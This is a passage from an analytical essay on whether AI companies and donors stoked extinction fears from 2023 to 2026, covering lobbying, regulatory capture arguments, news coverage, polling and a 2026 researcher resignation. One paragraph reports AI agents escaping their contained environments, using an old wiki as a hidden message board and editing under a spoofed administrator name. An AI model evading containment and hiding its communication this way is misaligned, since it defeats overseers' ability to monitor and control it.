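Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, told Wong that talk of extinction "makes the product seem more powerful". Wong added that anyone who believed it would be a fool not to invest. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* quotes Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, who called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff told the magazine that most of the executives meant well, but he thought they were bluffing, like a man in a quarrel who shouts "hold me back!" The Revolving Door Project's *AI Evangelists Won’t Stop Highlighting The Danger Of Their Technology* (2024) argues that start-ups also had to promote themselves harder because rising interest rates had made speculative loans scarce.

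These arguments are about incentives, and none of the three articles names an investor or customer whom the warnings persuaded. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, announced a multibillion-dollar investment in January 2023, four months before the statement.

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, has a more general theory of how critics help sellers. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), a paper about AI products that don't work as promised, summarises his argument that critics often exaggerate the technologies they attack, because a more powerful technology looks more dangerous. Vinsel calls this "criti-hype", criticism that "both needs and feeds on hype". If a company says that its program will soon do any job a person can do, and a critic replies that the program will therefore put everyone out of work, the critic has accepted the sales claim without checking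 it. A reader who sees two apparent opponents make the same claim may conclude that nobody disputes it.

The theory is older than ChatGPT and does not accuse anyone of bad faith. Vice applied it to AI doom in a podcast and admitted that its own technology desk often liked such stories. According to the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel complained in 2024 that academic critics of technology kept studying the latest hyped inventions, not yet in wide use, instead of those already hurting people.

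But criti-hype is a mistake only if the seller's claim is false. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, told Wong in 2023 that the new models were "just more data and parameters", with no fundamental change in how they worked. Wong agreed that GPT-4 was only an incremental improvement. AI has since advanced much further than that judgement suggested, and in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025) Wong himself described the industry's apocalyptic voices as "harder to dismiss". Although this doesn't make extinction likely, it weakens the case that the warnings were hype, because that case depended partly on a low estimate of the technology.

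By September 2026, the warnings were clearly bad publicity. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* describes labs "in full panic" about public dislike of AI and its data centers. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic after four months and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". His warning drew 142 million views on the social network X, and members of Congress from both parties called for action. According to Axios, the companies most feared that both parties would rush to slow or stop AI. Executives in 2023 may not have foreseen this backlash, so it is weak evidence of what they hoped to gain then.

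### Attention drawn away from present harms

Whittaker's main complaint, as she told Wong, was that "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" was hijacking attention from the problems that regulation needed to solve. Deborah Raji, the AI researcher who later criticised the Washington fellowships, said that talk of extinction drew people away from "tractable areas that we could start working on today". *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) made the related point that, in the history of technology, the people who control a machine have usually been a greater danger than the machine.

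In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna begin with Schumer's round of p(doom) figures, which they say come from "fantasy rather than data or empirical fact". They think such numbers let powerful people imagine themselves as heroes while ignoring people AI has already hurt. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his young daughters in January 2020 because a facial recognition system had wrongly matched his driver's licence to a thief on video. In 2023 they held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for eleven hours after another false match. Teenagers use image generators to make fake pornography of their classmates.

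The harms are real, but they are weak evidence about the motives of OpenAI or Anthropic, neither of which sells facial recognition to the police. Williams's arrest also came three years before extinction became a mainstream subject, so talk of extinction doesn't explain why officials had neglected the problem.

A fuller version of the distraction charge came from the German watchdog AlgorithmWatch. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI executives with the cigarette makers who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer every finding about smoking with a call for more research. In his view, AI executives found a new method, talking about enormous future dangers to make current ones look small. As a precedent, he cites Elon Musk, who he says promoted the hyperloop, an imaginary transport system,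 in 2013 to block a high-speed railway in California.

Kayser-Bril's best evidence comes from official documents. American and European papers on AI risk from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the wording of the extinction statement and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Kayser-Bril considers whether the executives agreed on this strategy at a secret meeting, but thinks it more likely that they saw how well the story worked and pushed it.

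The sequence shows that the warnings reached von der Leyen, but not that they led to weaker rules for the companies. The Commission's original 2021 draft of the European Union's AI Act had no duties for the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models, while the final law, adopted in 2024, does include such duties. Lawmakers added rules about large future risks to the rules about discrimination and surveillance.

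### Licences that keep out rivals

The investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that AI will not kill anyone, made the regulatory-capture argument most forcefully. In an essay defending AI, which his venture capital firm, a16z, published in June 2023, he borrowed economists' distinction between two groups that supported the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. "Baptists" wanted the ban for moral reasons, while "bootleggers" wanted it because they would get rich selling illegal drink. Andreessen argued that the bootleggers usually win. His example was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed to deal with banks that were "too big to fail" and which, he wrote, left those banks much larger.

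A month later Andreessen said on a podcast that big AI companies wanted "a government-protected cartel", according to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’* (Confino, 2023). A newcomer would need many lawyers and compliance staff, and the rules would also burden open-source AI, which developers publish for anyone to use. When Confino asked Andreessen's firm, a16z, which big companies he meant, a spokesperson declined to give examples. Andreessen sat on the board of Meta, itself a very big company, and a16z invests in the start-ups that would have to pay for compliance.

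Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain and once taught Altman, made the same charge that October. TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI* quotes him as saying that some large companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". Ng knew the industry from the inside, but he also had an interest in the matter because he headed a fund that builds AI start-ups.

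People with different politics accepted parts of this argument. *AI Risks*, an essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, argues that the regulations Altman and Mark Zuckerberg favoured would be expensive to follow and would probably protect the leading companies. *The political economy of artificial intelligence*, from the free-market R Street Institute, describes how regulatory capture can happen without a plot, as lawmakers respond to public anxiety, find that they lack expertise, and ask the companies to help write the rules.

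Altman's request for licences in May 2023 fits this account, since OpenAI would have benefited from being among the first licence holders. But a company that believed its own warnings would ask for much the same thing, so the request alone can't show whether the account is right. OpenAI's response to actual draft legislation is better evidence.

### What OpenAI wanted from Europe

Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published documents that Time had obtained from the European Commission. In June 2022 three OpenAI employees, worried that the AI Act would classify general-purpose systems as "high-risk", a category with strict duties on transparency and human oversight, met Commission officials in Brussels. Three months later the company followed up with a white paper.

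"By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote there about the language model that preceded ChatGPT, while conceding that customers could put it to high-risk uses. The company asked for several changes:

- an exemption for developers who forbid high-risk uses, check periodically for misuse and take reasonable steps against it;
- the removal of a clause that would have made a system high-risk if it produced text that readers might mistake for a person's;
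- permission to make safety improvements without a new official assessment each time;
- narrower rules for education and employment, so that a program could, for instance, draft exam questions for a teacher to check.

Some of the changes OpenAI sought were sensible. Under the draft, a developer would have lost its exemption if it had reason to suspect misuse, and OpenAI pointed out that this would reward companies for not looking for misuse. But the changes would also have saved OpenAI money and trouble. The European Parliament's text of June 2023 did not contain the clause on human-sounding text. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. OpenAI replied that policymakers had requested its views.

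The paper contradicts Altman's speeches less than it seems to, because OpenAI wrote it before releasing ChatGPT and was discussing GPT-3. A company can consistently think that its present product is fairly safe and that a much stronger one might be catastrophic. Still, the documents are evidence against the simple theory that the warnings were advertising, because OpenAI made its technology sound ordinary when it spoke to officials who could impose costs on it.

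Altman's behaviour in May 2023 is harder to defend. Days after he asked senators for regulation, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act. He soon withdrew the remark.

### The California test

California's Senate Bill 1047, proposed in 2024, was a better test because it dealt directly with catastrophe. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train (DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill*, 2024). Developers would have had to test these models for catastrophic risks before release and be able to switch them off (Maginative's *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California’s AI Safety Bill*). They would also have had to take "reasonable care" to prevent a catastrophe, or face lawsuits and penalties (Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt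 innovation*).

OpenAI opposed this bill. The bill spared small competitors, so OpenAI had little reason to support it if it wanted safety rules in order to burden them, but the bill did offer several rules that OpenAI could have supported if it feared disaster. In a letter of 21 August to Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, OpenAI (2024) said that it supported federal regulation instead. It warned that the bill would "slow the pace of innovation" and drive engineers out of the state, as quoted in PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. Wiener answered that the company had not criticised "a single provision". Two former OpenAI researchers publicly condemned its position.

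Andreessen's firm had already written to Wiener that the bill would create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" for a competitive industry (a16z, 2024). So the investors who dismissed the risk of extinction and the company whose chief executive had warned of it made similar complaints about the bill. Legislators also dropped a planned government body to oversee the largest models after the industry objected, although Altman had asked the Senate for a new agency a year earlier.

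OpenAI may have genuinely preferred federal law, since fifty different state laws would be a nuisance. This position also carried little risk for the company, because Congress was unlikely to pass a comprehensive law, according to *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on American AI regulation.

The other companies were divided. Anthropic had objected to an earlier draft, but on the same day as OpenAI's letter, it told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk also supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it in September. OpenAI's record suggests that it welcomed regulation in general but resisted the particular laws that would bind it, not that the industry had one plan.

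### Signatories with nothing to sell

Commercial motives explain even less about the academics. Wong conceded that at least some of the signatories, including Yoshua Bengio, seemed sincere. Geoffrey Hinton gave up a job at Google before he signed. Stuart Russell, another signatory who wasn't selling a chatbot, attacked the companies directly, which would make him an unlikely spokesman for a company campaign. *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can’t agree* (Taylor, 2023) reports Russell's view that the technology industry had obstructed regulation for so long that officials were "running around like headless chickens".

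Andreessen answers that scientists have other rewards. He quotes John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer, who helped build the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." A researcher who says that his invention might end the world is also saying that it is very important. Vanity may motivate some people, but it would have given Yann LeCun the same reason to warn of the danger. LeCun, who worked for Meta at the time, had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and had as much credit to claim, yet he dismissed the danger.

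Some executives had also voiced the fear long before they had anything to sell. In early 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote the sentence that Blumenthal read out at the Senate hearing. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who signed the extinction statement, told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. They can't have invented the idea to promote chatbots, but they may have talked about it more in 2023 because it had become useful. Someone who believes AI will be immensely powerful has reason both to fear it and to build it. Bender raised this question with Wong: "If you think this is so dangerous, why are you still building it?" The labs usually reply that others would build it anyway, less carefully, which is convenient for them but could still be correct.

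### Donors and companies together

Weiss-Blatt argues that rich donors who believed the warnings spread them to restrain AI, while Wong argues that companies spread them to sell it. These explanations conflict because a pause would have satisfied the donors but stopped OpenAI's most valuable work.

Critics sometimes cite the same person, FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried, in support of both stories. The Revolving Door Project treats him as the model for executives who ask for regulation so that they can shape it. Andreessen lists him among the wealthy donors to the "cult" of AI risk. Bankman-Fried did lobby for cryptocurrency rules and fund work on AI risk, but neither activity is evidence that AI companies and donors worked together in 2023.

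The two explanations can be combined if donors paid for sincere warnings and companies then used the alarm to get rules they liked. Andreessen's Baptists and bootleggers work together this way, without needing to agree on anything. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn belonged to both groups, since they funded AI-safety organisations and invested in Anthropic. But the combined theory holds only if the companies got those rules, and Congress never passed the licensing system that Altman suggested.

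### Company money in the 2026 elections

Some of the industry later spent heavily to prevent strict rules. Leading the Future, a political committee that launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, drew money from Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The committee wanted one light national policy in place of separate state laws, and an allied group announced a $10 million advertising campaign to promote it. The committee's first public target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state law on the safety of advanced AI and was running for Congress.

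In 2023 Andreessen accused big AI companies of wanting regulation to protect themselves. Two years later, his firm and a founder of OpenAI were funding the same campaign against regulation. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI's leaders had stoked fear to get strict laws, unless they had changed their minds about which laws would help them. Anthropic again took the opposite side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

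The industry's campaign groups did poorly in the November 2026 elections, and groups that favoured safety rules did well, according to the newsletter Transformer's analysis *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026). The results show that a very large budget could not guarantee a friendly Congress, but not that voters rejected the committee's message, because the analysis also found that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

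### Amodei's proposals and Sacks's reply

The capture argument came up again that month. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a law for the leading labs that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A lab would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause.

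*AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reported that David Sacks, a Trump adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture". He had already accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering" in October 2025, and a month after that he blamed donors for Americans' distrust of AI.

Parts of the plan could help Anthropic. Large labs can afford evaluators and legal staff more easily than a new competitor can, and Anthropic's employees would know more about the subject than most of the officials enforcing the law. The waiting period, however, would most hurt the lab with the strongest model. Anthropic was at or near the front, so it was proposing a delay that might well fall on itself. The delay could still benefit the leading labs as a group if it slowed everyone equally and preserved their order. Whether the law amounted to regulatory capture would depend on details such as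 which companies it covered, who chose the evaluators and whether a regulator could refuse Anthropic as readily as any other company.

### What a motive can show

If an executive would profit from issuing a warning whether or not it was true, the warning is weak evidence. It is stronger evidence when the speaker gives something up to make it, as Hinton did by leaving Google. The same reasoning applies to reassurance, and Andreessen had money in companies that strict regulation would have hurt. He attacks other people's motives in his essay, but concedes that it isn't enough to "identify the actors and impugn their motives", and that their arguments need an answer.

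AI companies' warnings are hard to judge because the people with the most at stake often know the most. Axios points out that the labs work with new models weeks before the public sees them, so their employees may be warning about things outsiders can't check. Ignoring the warnings would mean losing information, but trusting them would give the companies great influence over the rules. Outside testers with access to unreleased models could reduce the problem, since their findings would not depend on whether executives are sincere.

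The cigarette makers in Kayser-Bril's comparison had a strong motive to deny that smoking was dangerous, which helps to explain why they kept asking for more research. But the evidence that cigarettes cause cancer came from studies of smokers, not from the companies' motive.

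## How news coverage and public fear rose

Public alarm can grow without anyone directing it, and everyone involved may just be doing their job. Something happens that people can see for themselves, and a newspaper runs a striking story about it. Rival newsrooms see how many people read the story and look for their own. Readers who meet the same idea in several places begin to take it seriously. Reporters then ask officials about it, and any reply becomes another story.

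The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call this kind of process an availability cascade. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, explains that a belief spread this way seems more and more plausible because people keep hearing it, whatever the evidence for it. The belief may well be true, since a cascade spreads a warning about a real danger as readily as a false rumour. Evidence that the fear of 2023 spread this way would explain how it got so big, but wouldn't show that it was mistaken.

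Lichtenberg also describes a related process, the information cascade. Once enough people have visibly adopted a belief, a newcomer may rationally copy them instead of relying on private judgement. As a result, fifty people may hold the same opinion when only two or three of them have looked into the matter. Research suggests that these cascades often start almost arbitrarily, for example when a large account happens to share a post early.

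Early 2023 fits the pattern well. Large language models had existed for years, and Meta had released a chatbot, BlenderBot, in August 2022. Bareis (2026) recalls in *Ask Me Anything* that it gave wrong answers and flopped. ChatGPT, by contrast, had 100 million users by February 2023, so millions of people had tried the technology they were reading about.

Newsrooms then competed to publish alarming stories about AI. In January, the Daily Star, a British tabloid, had already predicted that humans "could go extinct" when robots rose up like the Terminator. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues argue that readers could have dismissed such headlines if they had stayed in the tabloids, but similar ones appeared in prestigious papers after Kevin Roose's column about Bing. They quote two analysts at the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, who call the competition a game of one-upmanship in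 which "the more outlandish the claims, the better". The question at the White House briefing on 30 March drew an official reaction, and the exchange became news even though people in the room laughed.

Advocates can strengthen a cascade at any of these points. The pause letter gave reporters a new event to cover and famous names to quote, as its organisers intended. Judging how much such efforts mattered requires looking at when coverage rose and what it was about.

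### Six times as many articles

The most careful count comes from Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*. They searched 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including CNN, Fox News, the BBC and the Times of India, for the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. After removing duplicates and articles whose text never mentioned AI, they had 5,846 left.

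The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over sixfold. The paper's abstract gives a tenfold rise, which its own counts do not support. Some outlets had barely covered the subject before. For example, only about 1 percent of Fox News's articles in the sample came from the first six months. Google may favour recent pages, which would exaggerate the growth somewhat, but the public's Google searches for AI rose in a similar pattern.

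Ryazanov and colleagues then used a program to label every sentence that mentioned AI with "semantic frames", which are standard descriptions of a type of situation and the roles in it. The frame for "warning", for instance, has a speaker and a topic. Unlike a count of gloomy words, this method can distinguish an expert who warns about AI from an AI tool that warns a doctor about a tumour.

The share of articles with at least one frame about danger, deception, weapons or crime rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. Frames of warning became up to three times as common, relative to all frames. The researchers also read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from each period. Before ChatGPT, AI was the source of the danger in about a third of them, and afterwards in about two-thirds. (In the rest, AI was a protection against some danger, or the sentence was neutral.)

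These percentages understate the increase in alarming coverage available to an ordinary reader. Multiplied by the monthly totals, they imply about 50 articles a month with some language of danger before ChatGPT and about 377 after it. If the share had stayed at its old level, there would still have been about 317. Roughly four-fifths of the growth in alarming articles therefore came from the growth in AI coverage overall, and a fifth from a darker tone. More AI coverage would have frightened more people even if editorial policy had not changed.

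Much of the darker tone was also unrelated to extinction. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute it mainly to specific misuses, such as fraudulent emails and cheating in exams. The second cause was talk of "AI risks" with no further explanation. Its share of the sentences about danger roughly doubled, from 13 to 28 percent by one rater's count and from 16 to 30.5 percent by the other's. Readers could take such a vague warning to mean lost jobs or the end of the world.

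### Product releases or letters

The jump in total coverage began around ChatGPT's release, four months before the pause letter, so no letter can have caused it. Ryazanov and colleagues stopped collecting on 31 May 2023, one day after the extinction statement, so their figures are almost no use for judging that statement's effect. The pause letter and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google fall inside the period, but an average over six months cannot separate their effect from that of GPT-4.

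Jascha Bareis, who studies technological hype at the University of Fribourg, gives the letters a larger role. Bareis read the websites of six chatbots, statements by prominent figures in technology, and 86 New York Times articles published between November 2022 and August 2024, and concluded that "the frenzy around chatbots reached its peak" with the pause letter. In Bareis's account, companies first presented chatbots as sources of knowledge, with invitations such as "Ask me anything". Journalists then reported on the bots' eerie side and portrayed competition between technology giants as a battle, and finally the letters added warnings of an apocalypse.

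Bareis interpreted hand-picked articles rather than counting coverage, so the "peak" is a judgement about tone and drama. Bareis also uses "hype" in a narrower sense, for promises that opportunists exaggerate, and sometimes treats it as settled that the catastrophe is implausible. Bareis is more persuasive on the New York Times, finding that it used the language of battle more than the companies' own chiefs did. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told the paper he was sometimes concerned when people used the word "race". In that case journalists were adding drama that their source had tried to take out, and no donor or company needed to ask them to do it.

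Google searches about extinction from AI rose sharply in the spring of 2023, after GPT-4's release and during the run of letters and resignations, and had fallen back by the autumn. This timing suggests that the products and the letters both mattered, but GPT-4 and the pause letter appeared only about two weeks apart, so their effects are nearly impossible to separate. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) summarises research by Xian and colleagues, which found that later coverage of chatbots spiked at both major AI breakthroughs and policy debates.

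Sweden is a useful comparison because American donors and senators had less reason to care about its newspapers. Bruinsma and colleagues collected 74 Swedish opinion pieces published between 2000 and October 2023 that discussed AI more than in passing. Three academics sorted them by whether risk was central to the argument. Risk was not central in 32 of them, while 31 dealt with concrete, short-term risks such as biased facial recognition and 11 with long-term or existential ones.

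The number of articles climbed from January 2023. Most of the growth was in articles about short-term risks, while coverage of long-term risks grew more modestly. One article about existential risk accused the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. Göteborgs-Posten published it on 18 February 2023, more than a month before the pause letter. Swedes could evidently arrive at the frightening argument without the letter, although they were exposed to its advocates. Max Tegmark, who initiated the letter, is Swedish and often appears in the country's press.

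Academics wrote most of the 11 Swedish articles about existential risk, and the only mathematician among them wrote four. Politicians and computer scientists wrote none. In a sample this small, one prolific professor can give the impression of a movement without belonging to a coordinated campaign.

A larger collection of articles suggests that extinction never dominated news coverage of AI risks. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to sort the harms described in 31,252 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Social, economic and environmental risks were the most common. In the United States, right-leaning outlets wrote most about criminals and other malicious users, while left-leaning outlets wrote most about social and economic harm.

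### What Americans told pollsters

More news coverage does not necessarily mean more fear. According to agenda-setting theory, which Bruinsma and colleagues use, the press influences which subjects people think about more than what they think of them. To find out whether fear rose, a pollster has to ask the same question before and after the coverage increased.

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared. It rose to 52 percent by August 2023, then hardly moved, at 51 percent in 2024 and 50 percent in 2025. Concern therefore stayed high after searches about extinction had died down. This suggests that a burst of publicity alone did not produce the concern, since some of it would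 then be expected to fade. But Pew's question is about AI in daily life, so the results don't distinguish people worried about a grandchild's homework from people worried about human extinction.

Monmouth University asked Americans directly whether they worried that intelligent machines could one day threaten the existence of the human race. In 2015, 44 percent were at least somewhat worried. In a poll that began in late January 2023, 55 percent were. At that point Roose had not yet talked with Bing's chatbot, OpenAI had not released GPT-4, and neither letter existed. Years of advocacy and several decades of films may have contributed to the 11-point rise, but a majority of Americans reported this worry before the 2023 letters could have caused it.

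One-off polls that advocacy groups commission at the height of an alarm are much less informative. In July 2023, YouGov asked 1,001 American voters about the exact wording of the extinction statement on behalf of the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for stricter rules. Seventy percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. With no earlier poll for comparison, the result cannot show a rise. Respondents could also agree without saying what they would give up for this priority or how likely they thought extinction was. When Harvard's undergraduate association asked 273 students about the same sentence in 2024, only about 40 percent agreed.

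Several trackers found that opinion on data centers moved from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. Lichtenberg reports that Gallup and the Economist/YouGov poll both found at least 71 percent opposed to a data center in their own area, more opposition than nuclear plants get. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 77 percent worried about higher electricity prices. None of these questions mentions extinction, and cheaper electricity might change some of the answers.

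### One evening at Harvard

Polls can show that opinion changed but not why. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) measured the effect of one event. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, answered questions and counterarguments from Harvard physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes, and then took questions from the audience.

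About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered the same anonymous questions before and after. They chose from seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent range to 60–80 percent.

The average rose by only about six percentage points, from 50.5 to 56.9. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 moved up and six moved down. As its title would suggest, the event had attracted people who were already worried, and most of their fear predated it.

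Prior knowledge made a big difference. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers. Nearly every American was new to the subject in the spring of 2023, so a single striking interview or headline could have had more effect then than it would today.

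This evidence is limited for several reasons. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study, and Kestin was the moderator. People who have just listened to an argument may feel some pressure to agree with it, even on an anonymous form. The study had no comparison group and measured opinions only that evening, so the newcomers may have become less worried within days. They also heard a speaker for an hour, while most people in 2023 would have seen a headline and perhaps two minutes of television.

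### Whether extinction crowded out present harms

Critics including Meredith Whittaker and Deborah Raji called the 2023 warnings a distraction, a claim that can be tested. If talk of extinction used up the public's attention, interest in bias, surveillance and other present harms should have fallen after the spring of 2023, followed by declines in funding and legislation to address them.

On the whole, warnings about extinction did not draw attention away from AI's present harms. Google searches for "AI ethics", "algorithmic bias", Whittaker, Raji and several organisations that work on present harms were higher after that spring than before it. Whittaker and Emily Bender also gained Twitter followers unusually fast while extinction was in the news. Reporters looking for critics of the letters may have turned to them. Copyright is a possible exception, since searches for it tended to dip when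 searches about extinction rose, though they too were higher by the end of the year.

Funders also kept supporting work on AI's present effects on people. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the league $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. The Distributed AI Research Institute, whose founder Timnit Gebru was one of the pause letter's sharpest critics, also received a larger grant that month. On 1 November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for such work.

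In 2023, members of Congress introduced bills on workers' rights, deepfakes, privacy and interference in elections. President Biden's executive order dealt at length with discrimination and fraud. The clearest example on the critics' side is Britain's AI Safety Summit that November, where three of the four discussions of risk were about subjects related to extinction, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said other international bodies already handled such harms.

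This evidence shows that attention to present harms grew in absolute terms, but not how much it would have grown if nobody had mentioned extinction. Interest in AI of every kind was rising, so the critics may have received a smaller share of a much larger total. Foundations also take months to approve a grant, so some of the 2023 money may reflect decisions made before the letters. But if an imaginary threat had taken over the debate, as the strong version of the complaint holds, attention to present harms should have fallen, and there was no general decline.

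### The Coxon resignation

The alarm of September 2026 was far larger than anything in 2023, at least by the measures available online. It began on the evening of 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, who was 27, wrote seven posts on X saying he had left Anthropic because it and OpenAI were racing irresponsibly towards superintelligence. By 13 September the thread had 169 million views, according to a programmer's blog post, *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

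More senior people had written much the same before. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and his post drew roughly 1 million views in its first two days. Lichtenberg, who collected these figures, treats Coxon's total as a number of accounts. But a view on X means only that a post appeared on a screen, and one person can add several, so the number of readers must have been lower. Even so, Coxon's total was far higher than Leike's or Sharma's.

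The usual reactions followed within about two days. Coxon gave interviews, and a Wikipedia article about him appeared the day after his post, as Pearl (2026) noted in *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, who was already working on legislation to pause AI, arranged a briefing for colleagues. Each reaction gave news organisations another reason to describe the original post.

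Lichtenberg attributes the difference mainly to data centers. Hardly anyone objected to them when Hinton resigned in 2023, but by the time Coxon resigned they were among the least popular projects an American town could be offered. In this explanation, people who already resented the industry were ready to believe that it was also dangerous. This is plausible, but the dates fit only loosely. Hardly anyone noticed Sharma's warning, which came in the same month that opinion on data centers began to turn. If anger over electricity bills made the difference, it must have taken the spring and summer to build up.

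Other things had also changed by September. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* gives much of the credit to Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic. He publicly backed Coxon, put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent, and wrote that the company still had no plan for controlling superintelligence. Two more of its safety researchers supported Coxon's account, and then the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Companies usually deny a departing critic's claims, but these statements gave readers no such reassurance from Anthropic.

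AI agents had also got out of the closed environments meant to contain them. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, published the day after Coxon's thread, lists three such incidents. In one, OpenAI's agents had used an old German-language wiki as a message board and made some of their edits under a copy of an administrator's name with one Cyrillic letter in it. The public had learned about this only a few days earlier, although OpenAI had apparently known for months. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had asked the American government to support tools for slowing AI development. Readers in September could connect a researcher's warning to actual incidents, which was harder to do with Leike's warning in 2024.

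Luck could also explain some of the difference between 1 million views and 169 million, since a cascade may start because one influential account happened to share a post at the right hour. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore not evidence that he was more right than Sharma.

### Whether anyone organised it

Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's post, published weeks before a share sale that might value Anthropic at $2 trillion, as either a public-relations disaster or calculated "fear marketing". It would have been odd marketing, since Coxon accused the company of behaving irresponsibly and Hubinger told future shareholders that it did not know how to control its most important product. Coxon could not gain from a higher share price, because he had left before any of his shares vested.

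In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) blames the effective altruists instead. He argues that Coxon was not an innocent programmer frightened by his own work. In 2021 Coxon had been a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change politics, which had reportedly received money from effective-altruist funds. The following year he reportedly won a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Goertzel points out that effective altruists have long advised talented young people to join AI companies and change them from within. He infers that Coxon timed his exit for maximum effect, with the support of a network.

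If these facts are right, Coxon probably held his fears before he entered a laboratory, so his resignation and warning are weaker evidence that something he saw there would frighten a neutral observer. But a scholarship four years earlier is not payment for seven posts, and Goertzel himself calls the exact figure "online gossip" and concedes that Coxon's alarm seems heartfelt. Goertzel's case for orchestration rests on who Coxon knew and what they believed. The same could be said of Leike or Sharma, whose posts spread much less widely.

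More direct evidence came ten days later on the conservative site RedState. In *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*, Smith (2026) wrote that Coxon had denied having outside help, and that new reporting had revealed a public-relations firm at work. Hidden professional help is a sign investigators look for when they suspect astroturfing, and a false denial would be a good reason to trust Coxon less.

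How much the public-relations firm's involvement explains depends on when the firm began work and who paid it. A researcher overwhelmed by interview requests might hire publicists to handle them, in which case they would have arrived after the first hundred million views. If the firm had helped write the thread, choose the date and line up supporters, and a donor had paid for this work, that would be a coordinated campaign. Even then, one would have to explain why this launch reached so many more people than the others had. Publicists also could not have made Anthropic's chief executive agree with the researcher.

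## Whether expert estimates of extinction risk changed

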